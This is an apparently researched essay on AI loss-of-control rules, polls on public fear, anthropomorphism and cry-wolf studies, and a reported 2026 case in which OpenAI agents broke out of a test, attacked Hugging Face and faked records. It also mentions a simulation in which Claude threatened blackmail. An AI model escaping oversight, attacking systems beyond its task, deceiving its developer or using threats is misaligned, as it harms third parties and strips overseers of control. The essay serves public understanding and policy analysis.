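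The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to ALLAI (2025), it is one of four risks that need particular attention, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. Under the code, companies must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, then assess each model's abilities and tendencies and reduce the risk until it falls below that level (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

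| Text | What counts as loss of control | Must someone be hurt? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The AI pursues an unintended goal outside testing | No | Report within 15 days and obey any shutdown order |
| SB 53 | Undefined | Yes, for a report | Report within 15 days |
| EU code | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Assess and reduce the risk in advance |

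The EU's definition is the closest to the ordinary meaning of the words. By that definition, OpenAI did not completely lose control in July, because it could still shut the models down. But the code also covers what might happen. Before an attack takes place, a company following the code should examine tendencies like the forbidden probing that increased during the research model's training.

SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena had found in July that three of the law's four categories of incident required actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. Lawmakers had narrowed some of those categories by amendment, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's records. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its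 developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test meant to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public didn't know whether the agents had hidden anything. The faked records that came to light in August strengthen the case for deception, but the requirement of greater catastrophic risk remains hard to meet.

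SB 1047, the earlier bill with the kill switch, might have covered more. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress at the time and had a political interest in saying so, but the bill's definition of a safety incident gives him some support. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and it didn't require anyone to be hurt. However, the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that this one did.

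Some technology executives who opposed SB 1047 dismissed its premise as "science fiction", and eight members of Congress from California called the dangers "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, so the comparison to science fiction may not fully explain the veto.

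The July attack has had a clearer effect on OpenAI's position. The company's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. SB 53 had failed to cover the attack, and the request reversed the company's earlier position.

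## What such stories do to public perception of risk

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on September 30, 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Stories of escaped AI may have contributed to this concern, but so may warnings from researchers and fear of losing a job, and a poll can't separate these influences. An experiment can isolate the effect of a single text, but usually in conditions unlike those in which people normally hear such stories.

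### The stories people already knew

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a representative sample of people in Britain about eight common stories of what AI might bring. Four were hopeful, such as an easier life, and four were fearful, such as machines rising up against people. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. Only two of the eight stories appealed to people more than they worried them, so at least two of the hopeful stories mainly worried people. A quarter of respondents associated AI primarily with robots. Many felt powerless over its development, which they thought companies and governments controlled.

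Cave and colleagues measured how people reacted to the stories, but not where they had heard them. Films are a likely source. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. It also cites a survey in which 58 percent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, without separating the three. Newspaper coverage was less gloomy, at least in *The New York Times*, the paper that researchers studied most closely. Over three decades, it published more optimistic than pessimistic coverage of AI.

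Since nearly everyone has seen the films, researchers can't easily find a comparison group of people who grew up without them.

### Experts as a yardstick

Comparing the public with experts is one way to look for distortion. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios about the future, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 scenarios chosen at random from 71. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging a scenario overall. The two groups largely agreed about criminal uses of AI but disagreed about letting it decide legal cases.

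These gaps don't measure how wrong the public is, because most of the scenarios have not happened and people who work on AI have reasons to think well of it. Some experts are worried too. In a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out badly for humanity at about one in three. Brauner and colleagues report this as a third of the experts considering it bad, which is a different claim and shows that a statistic can change even between academic papers.

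It is also unclear whether people fear AI because they know little about it. Brauner and colleagues describe one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and others in which technically competent people trusted it more. In a YouGov survey of 1,110 Americans in late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, 36 percent of respondents were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

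Across the 71 scenarios in the team's earlier survey of 1,100 Germans, how likely people thought a scenario was had no significant relation to how positively they viewed it. Average ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4 percent of the variation in how positively people viewed the scenarios, with standardized weights of +0.71 for benefit and −0.50 for risk. This is a correlation between averages, so it can't show what would happen if someone changed their mind about a likelihood. But it suggests that better estimates of likelihood may not calm people down, and that a story can make people dislike an imagined future without convincing them that it will happen.

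### Polls before and after July 2026

To learn whether the attack on Hugging Face changed opinion, pollsters would have had to ask the same question shortly before and after it became public in mid-July. Most of the available polls used different questions.

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports results from a YouGov survey for Yahoo News, conducted nine months before the attack. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll that ended six weeks before the attack. Quinnipiac University (2026) polled Americans in March. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. The table paraphrases the questions.

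| Date | Poll and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo News, 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to become too advanced for humans to control? | 63% very or somewhat likely |
| October 2025 | Same poll | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac University, adults | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm |
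| May 29 to June 3, 2026 | Jain, 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University, adults | Same question as in March | 53% more harm |
| September 2026 | Same poll | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC, adults | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |

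June's poll asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, while September's asked how concerned people were about it, so the rise from 27 to 73 percent is weak evidence that the attack nearly tripled the fear of extinction. A person who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can reasonably be very concerned. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noticed that in similar YouGov polls, an answer to "how concerned are you" may or may not take account of how probable the person thinks the outcome is. Even the two polls that asked about likelihood, both taken before the attack, differed by 26 points.

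Pollsters asked only one question in the table both before and after July, the one about daily life, and the answers hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because people could become more afraid of escaped AI without expecting it to affect their daily lives.

YouGov has the longest series of polls on whether people fear human extinction from AI. On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Worried that earlier questions in the survey had primed people, YouGov repeated the poll with a different lead-in and the option of calling such an outcome impossible, and again found 46 percent. The figure was 43 percent in YouGov's November 2023 survey of 1,989 adults. A year later it was 36 percent, as MarketingProfs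 reported.

Colonel Hamilton's story of a drone that killed its operator went viral between the first two of these dates, and the *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI came out six weeks later. Neither had a visible effect on the series. Concern might have fallen further without them, but this is some evidence against the idea that one vivid story can frighten a whole country.

Concern rose again during 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could have heard the same escape stories, so the stories alone can't explain why only one became more worried. The split fits Kahan and colleagues' argument that people judge risks partly by their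 political values.

Any rise since July would be hard to attribute to the attack. On September 8, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned and said neither company was acting responsibly. According to SmarterArticles, days later a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Company leaders were also calling for a slowdown, and candidates were campaigning on AI before the midterm elections. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that about half of Americans in a June survey were already more concerned than excited about AI.

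In the autumn polls, escaped AI was a common fear but not most people's main one. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac's September poll, however, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing so.

### Does human-like wording matter?

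Critics of AI coverage often object to anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human traits such as wanting or scheming. They assume this wording changes what readers believe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science.

Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the systems that recommend products and videos. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version with or without human-like wording. For example, the human-like version included the claim that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and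 after reading, and the researchers compared how much the answers changed in each group.

They judged the results by Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as likely if the wording has an effect as if it has none. A factor of 1/5 means the reverse. Hou and colleagues treated anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. A Bayes factor is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, since that also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was before the data were seen. Someone who thought an effect and no effect equally likely, and then saw data favoring no effect by 7 to 1, should be about 88 percent sure that there is none.

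When results for both technologies were combined, the data favored no effect from describing a system as if it were a person on 12 of 13 outcomes, and were inconclusive on the other. For fear of losing control of AI, the data favored no effect by 7.1 to 1. Participants also ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, which is close to a measure of whom they saw as the actor. Describing the AI as if it were a person did not lead them to blame it more, with the data favoring no effect by 7.3 to 1.

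For language models alone, however, the loss-of-control result was inconclusive, at 1.9 to 1. Hou and colleagues also defined "an effect" as typically about half a point on a five-point scale, so their method is better at ruling out effects of that size than tiny ones. Their articles were also calm explanations, and none portrayed a machine as resentful. Replacing "processes" with "thinks" in such an article is a much smaller change than replacing "used a password" with "broke free".

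### What frightening articles changed

Another 97 people read excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI, taken from a research overview, a newspaper article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers before and after reading, but not with anyone else's, so anything else that changed between the two surveys can look like an effect of the excerpts.

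The readers came to see AI's impact on society less positively (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). Evidence of a change in their fear of loss of control, the fear closest to the escape stories, was inconclusive (Bayes factor of 0.68), and their agreement with the statements about it fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07.

That drop is misleading because the statements changed. Before reading, participants considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, including among people who read about shopping recommendations. The table gives the average changes on five-point scales.

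| Articles | Readers | Fear of losing control | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's social impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendations, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendations, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
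| Catastrophic risks | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Fear of losing control fell least among those who read about catastrophe. It fell about a fifth of a point less than among readers of the language-model articles, a difference that the change of questions doesn't explain. The difference may be due to chance. Hou and colleagues did not test it, but they have published their data, so others could. Comparing the groups also strengthens their finding on safety testing. Those questions changed too, but confidence rose in the other four groups, so the new questions can't explain why it fell among those who read about catastrophe.

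Hou and colleagues also conclude that the frightening articles led people to describe a chatbot in more human terms in a short writing task. They call the evidence "strong", but the Bayes factor is 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own threshold. In the next paragraph they call a slightly larger value, 2.89, "weak". Scary stories could plausibly lead people to talk about machines as if they were alive, but this remains unproven.

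### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

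The polls are consistent with this. In October, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. People also don't seem to worry much about extinction. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

This is good evidence against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about individual readers. The critics can reasonably reply that a survey respondent can be very concerned about ten things at once, while a legislature has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. An experiment on readers would not detect whether extinction displaces other subjects from hearings or front pages. Testing that would mean tracking what committees and editors drop when an escape story breaks.

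### Films and autonomous weapons

Young and Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, asked Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films with frightening armed machines they had seen. People who had watched more of these films were more opposed to the weapons.

People choose their own films, so this doesn't show that the films caused the opposition. Someone who already distrusts armed machines may enjoy stories that fit that view. Young and Carpenter also reminded some participants of popular culture before asking their opinions. The reminder strengthened the link between films and opposition among the heaviest viewers, whom they call "sci-fi geeks". Most participants were not heavy viewers, so a campaigner who mentions *The Terminator* may mainly influence its fans.

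Opposition to autonomous weapons isn't a mistake either. A viewer could draw a sensible conclusion from an impossible plot, much as President Reagan did from *WarGames*. People who trusted safety testing less after reading about catastrophic risks may also have ended up closer to the truth, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that year. None of these experiments had a benchmark for judging whether a shift in opinion was an error.

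### A study that could settle it

No published experiment has tracked the effects of hearing false escape stories repeatedly over years, which is how people heard about the four robots in Japan. Researchers could now design such an experiment, because the detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack provide correct answers to some factual questions.

1. Recruit a representative panel and ask which escape stories people have heard and believe.
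2. Ask about a real incident in terms of its threat model: who or what acted, by what route, how often such things happen and what stopped it. The reports answer all of these except the question of frequency, for which researchers could at least record how far people's estimates moved.
3. Ask separately how worried people are, so that a justified worry doesn't count as an error.
4. Have people divide an imaginary budget among remedies, such as better passwords, outside testing and an off switch. This forces the choice that ordinary surveys leave out.
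5. Assign people by chance to receive escape stories, accurate accounts of incidents or unrelated articles, a few minutes' reading each month for a year.
6. Repeat the questions at the end, and again six months later.

Each group would need far more people than the 97 in the catastrophe group of Hou's experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1², or about 1,570 people. If a third drop out over the year, researchers would have to recruit about 2,350 per group, or roughly 7,000 in all.

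The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides part of a baseline. It reports answers to the same core questions from representative samples of 1,330 Americans in February and March and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. The second survey closed two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Another round would give a cleaner comparison than any in the table of polls, though its results would also reflect other events in the autumn.

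Ethics would limit the main experiment, because researchers can't spend a year convincing thousands of people of something false. They could use labeled fiction, but that would measure the effect of fiction rather than hoaxes. They could instead find people who already believe a false story, correct it for a random half and see whether that half's answers about the real incident improve. If the answers improved, the false story must have been sustaining some of the wrong ones.

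## Whether they help or hurt credible warnings

Stories of escaped AI may help credible warnings by making an abstract danger vivid and bringing it to people who can act, as *WarGames* did when it prompted President Reagan to ask whether something like its plot could happen. They may also hurt, because people who have heard several false alarms may discount the next warning even if it is true. The same story could do both if it got AI onto a committee's agenda but left half the members convinced that the subject is hype.

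Researchers have hardly studied either effect for AI. The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, where officials issue many warnings and then check whether the storm arrived.

### What false alarms do to tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they are a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz produced the effect in a laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then canceling them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, each false alarm made people trust the warnings less.

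Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) looked for the effect in American casualty records from 1986 to 2004. Their statistical model compared otherwise similar tornadoes that differed in the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false alarms. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, the model predicted 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries per tornado. These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter inferred people's behavior from the casualties rather than observing it.

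Within a month of severe weather in their county, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done, and reported the results in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. For each 10-point rise in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that someone took any protective action fell by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 39 percent. Yet people did not seem to know their county's ratio. Almost 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Perhaps people learn from particular bad experiences without keeping count, but the survey can't show that, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result.

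Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 1 percent for each extra point in their estimate. When asked how false alarms affected them, 58 percent said they became more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38 percent said they became more likely to second-guess them.

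Chance probably doesn't explain this disagreement, because Lim and colleagues' estimates, judging by the published p-values, are precise enough to rule out a drop as large as the one Trainor and colleagues reported. But Trainor's team interviewed people soon after a particular storm, when most Americans did not yet get emergency alerts on their phones, while Lim's team asked an online panel to remember past tornadoes.

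Other evidence is also mixed. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical storm. In an experiment with winter weather warnings, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Stating the probability of the storm did improve it, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

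In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a forecaster named Spann says he has "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2011. Almost 80 percent of the warnings there were false, but that is close to the national figure, so the city's false alarm rate alone doesn't explain much. Trainor and colleagues noted that most earlier studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect. False alarms can apparently weaken warnings, but not reliably.

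### What carries over to AI

The weather research concerns official warnings, not films or hoaxes, so it has little bearing on a story like the one about four robots in Japan. It is more relevant to what companies, officials and researchers say about AI, though that comparison also has problems.

The largest is that nobody keeps an agreed record of AI warnings. A tornado warning covers a specific area and period, so the weather service can later count it as a hit or a false alarm. A warning that AI may one day escape human control has no deadline, so it can't clearly be counted as a false alarm. Even finished episodes are hard to score, as the table shows.

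| Episode | Why a critic might call it a false alarm | Why someone else might not |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | The bots had no secret plans | Newspapers raised the alarm, not the researchers |
| OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI withheld it as risky, then released it the same year | OpenAI warned only of misuse and was unsure about withholding it |
| Colonel Hamilton's drone, 2023 | The test never took place | He was illustrating a kind of failure that does happen |
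| Mythos and classified systems, June 2026 | Officials said it had not exploited the flaws it found | It found weaknesses in sensitive systems within hours |
| The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | The critic would have to believe that someone staged it | The victim reported the break-in |

A critic who counts only the last of the five episodes as a valid alarm gets a false alarm ratio of 80 percent, slightly higher than for tornado warnings, while someone who accepts every excuse in the right-hand column gets a ratio of zero. The critic is also holding one source responsible for another's mistakes, because these alarms came from newspapers, companies, a colonel and a senator, whereas the National Weather Service issues all official tornado warnings.

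The people who warn about AI may also profit from it. Unlike the National Weather Service, which doesn't profit from storm warnings, an AI company that calls its model dangerously capable is also advertising the model. Antivirus companies had a similar conflict of interest when they warned about the Michelangelo virus. Listeners therefore have a reason to discount a company's warning even if the company has never raised a false alarm.

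Tornado warnings also have an obvious response, taking shelter, and researchers can count how many people do it. Someone who believes a warning about AI can do little except support a policy or avoid a product. The responses that matter most come from lawmakers and AI companies' staff, and none of the tornado studies involved people like them.

Failing to warn also damages credibility, and this finding probably does carry over. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave people points to spend on protection over ten seasons. Compared with people given accurate forecasts, those whose forecasts often raised false alarms spent less. Those whose forecasts often missed a bad season spent more, even when a safe season was forecast, because they had stopped believing the forecasts. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* makes a similar point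 about volcanoes. Observers later judged the evacuation at La Soufrière in 1976 and 1977 justified although no eruption followed, but they went on criticizing the failures to warn at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019.

By analogy, OpenAI's failure to notice that its agents were attacking another company was a missed alarm. It should have reduced trust in the company's reassurances more than trust in its warnings. That would fit the experiment in which people who read about catastrophic risks lost confidence in safety testing.

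### The marketing charge and GPT-2

Many people were suspicious of OpenAI's admission on July 21. In the *Guardian*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described a pattern in the company's announcements going back to 2019. If OpenAI proclaims how dangerous its AI is, he argued, "investors will hear how powerful it is". Wilkins (2026) relayed his argument in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* and accused the company of using scare tactics to manipulate opinion.

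The precedent was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 while publishing only a much smaller version. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said people might use such models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". He called the decision an experiment and admitted the company was not sure it was right. News reports described GPT-2 simply as an AI too dangerous to release.

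A day after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that many academic researchers in the field thought it was doing so only for publicity. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modeling, replicated the model that August. OpenAI released the full version in November. Wilkins links the announcement to Microsoft's later investment of $1 billion, but the timing doesn't show that the warning, rather than the model itself, attracted the money.

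OpenAI's 2019 predictions about what people might do with GPT-2 are a fair reason to be suspicious of how it presents its models, but a poor reason to doubt that the July attack took place. In 2026 OpenAI was describing something that had already happened to another company, and that company could dispute its account.

Most of the critics whom journalists quoted in July accepted this. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, calling the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She complained that it made the attack seem less serious. OpenAI had presented the matter as a partnership with Hugging Face, whereas she had expected someone to go to prison. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it a "PR announcement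 first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, found the story "a little too clean" because both companies came out of it looking good.

They have a point about the presentation. The charge that OpenAI invented the attack is another matter, and the evidence against it is strong:

- Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, when it did not know whose model was responsible. It had already hired outside forensic specialists and gone to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on July 20, still without OpenAI's name. An advertisement for OpenAI would have had to begin with five days of not mentioning it.
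- The benchmark existed beforehand. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, points to the paper describing it, which academics had published on May 11.
- Outsiders examined the records. Besides METR and Redwood Research, who took no payment, OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. The METR and Redwood researchers also corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents had attacked, which they would have had little reason to do if they were helping with a publicity stunt.

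These checks have limits. CrowdStrike was OpenAI's own adviser, and METR and Redwood Research saw only the records that OpenAI gave them. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* pointed out that Hugging Face's assurance about its public models rested on the company's own investigation. Hundreds of security chiefs reviewed Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), but their review is no substitute for independent access to the servers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Hugging Face's report, by contrast, included lines of code and evidence from its systems. An outsider can still doubt details of OpenAI's account, but a hoax would have required Hugging Face to fabricate evidence and mislead law enforcement.

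The affair also hurt OpenAI in ways that a publicity stunt would have avoided. Experts suspected that the models had crossed a danger line in the company's own risk policy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm from its models (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*). Some of the affected websites belonged to governments and universities.

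OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the week after the admission to push for a fast rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). He had a motive to show that the model was powerful, but also a strong motive not to look reckless to officials.

### The claim that someone staged it

A more extreme version of the charge is that companies or governments are staging rogue-AI incidents to justify new laws. Two articles illustrate this claim but are not evidence for it. *Are You Ready for the Rogue AI Psy-Op?* (2026), on the fringe website Health Impact News, predicted that a faked AI attack would cause deaths or huge financial losses by the end of the year, and that the resulting rules would control people instead of AI. Kyrylenko's *The “Rogue AI” Scare* (2026) asked in its headline whether the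 scare was a "new globalist push".

Anyone who staged the attack to justify the AI Kill Switch Act would presumably have chosen one that the bill clearly covered. This attack began in a test, so it might be exempt from reporting. People who believe it was staged might still point out that the bill was drafted before Hugging Face's announcement.

In *The Great AI Escape*, Heusser (2026), who runs a software consultancy, wonders whether OpenAI and Hugging Face colluded for commercial gain, because Nvidia agreed within weeks to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion, about three times its earlier valuation. He admits that he has no evidence. A break-in would normally worry a buyer, and it is unclear what OpenAI would have gained from a sale to Nvidia.

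Bode argues in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* that frightened lawmakers will pass laws that AI companies have written to shut out competitors. That is reasonable to watch for even if the attack was real, because companies can take advantage of an incident they did not stage.

The staging theory could do more harm than the marketing charge because a real disaster would seem to confirm it. If an AI system did kill people, readers of Health Impact News would already have an explanation for it. Linda Moulton Howe's story about the robots was protected against contrary evidence in the same way.

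### Three kinds of damage

The evidence of blanket disbelief, the rejection of every report of an escape because earlier ones were false, comes only from individuals. Heusser opens his article with the 2017 chatbots and the 2023 drone, then treats the Hugging Face attack as the latest in the series. He wrote it on September 19, more than three weeks after the technical reports came out, and he had read them. He was right that the outside researchers did not get all of the data, but he also wondered whether someone had told a bot to write the agents' message board as a kind of short story, a theory that doesn't explain how Hugging Face lost its credentials.

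Nobody has measured how many people reason this way. Polls show widespread fear of AI, which suggests that they are a minority, although a person can fear AI and still distrust OpenAI. Bode dislikes the industry at least as much as Heusser does and complains about the same kind of hype, yet he read Hugging Face's timeline and accepted the attack as a milestone. So false stories don't force people to disbelieve every report, and Heusser might have doubted OpenAI even without those stories.

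Doubt was also sensible in July, when the public had only the two companies' accounts to rely on. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune that OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack. This kind of doubt improves warnings because more details can resolve it.

Fatigue is different from disbelief, since a tired person may accept that a warning is true and still not respond. In Carnation, Washington, for example, a siren that warns of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times in four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said that next time she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. But the effect was uneven, and the director of the senior center said the false alarms had left the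 center better prepared.

It has been claimed, but not shown, that repeated stories about AI cause fatigue. Bode says stories of escaped software appear "every few weeks like clockwork", but he still wrote a long article about this one. Polls don't show people losing interest either, since concern about extinction rose during 2025. A better test would compare the attention equally serious incidents receive as reports accumulate, but nobody has published one.

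Fatigue could also affect the staff who handle alarms, as it does nurses in intensive care units. But the best-documented case of ignored warnings at OpenAI had another cause. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed executives that nobody was properly monitoring the new models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Nothing in the quoted report suggests that the executives had heard too many false alarms.

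These stories could plausibly draw attention to the wrong safeguard. This may be the most serious of the three harms, because it can affect people who believe the warning. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow that the phrase "going rogue" puts the blame on the model when the company had botched its own experiment. Hutchins thought the real story was that OpenAI had reduced the guardrails, run the models in a poor sandbox and not watched them closely enough. Someone who hears only that an AI rebelled is more likely to ask for an off switch, which OpenAI already had.

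Some lawmakers focused on an off switch, but their bill predated the rogue-AI coverage. Others proposed more useful measures. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to OpenAI's admission by calling for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. It is still unknown whether escape stories drew support away from better monitoring, though headlines about catastrophe did not displace other concerns in experiments.

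Blaming only the humans could also lead to the wrong safeguards. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an expert named Cools said that switching off the safeguards was "a human decision" and that the AI had followed instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Toner's center, told the newspaper that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking. Cools's explanation is incomplete because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A better sandbox and intact filters would therefore not be enough, and OpenAI also needed to change how it trained the agents.

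Hugging Face's own repairs were mostly routine. The company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, replaced credentials and tightened the controls on its servers. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, because the attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend. Existing filters on commercial models had already hampered its staff's investigation, so the stricter filters that a frightened public might well demand would not have helped them.

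## How communicators should respond

Most of what researchers know about correcting false stories comes from work on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) turns that work into practical advice. All 22 authors agreed on every point, according to the University of Bristol. The handbook doesn't discuss escaped AI, so anyone who applies its advice to the stories of the killer drone or the four robots in Japan is assuming that people give up those beliefs much as they give up other false beliefs.

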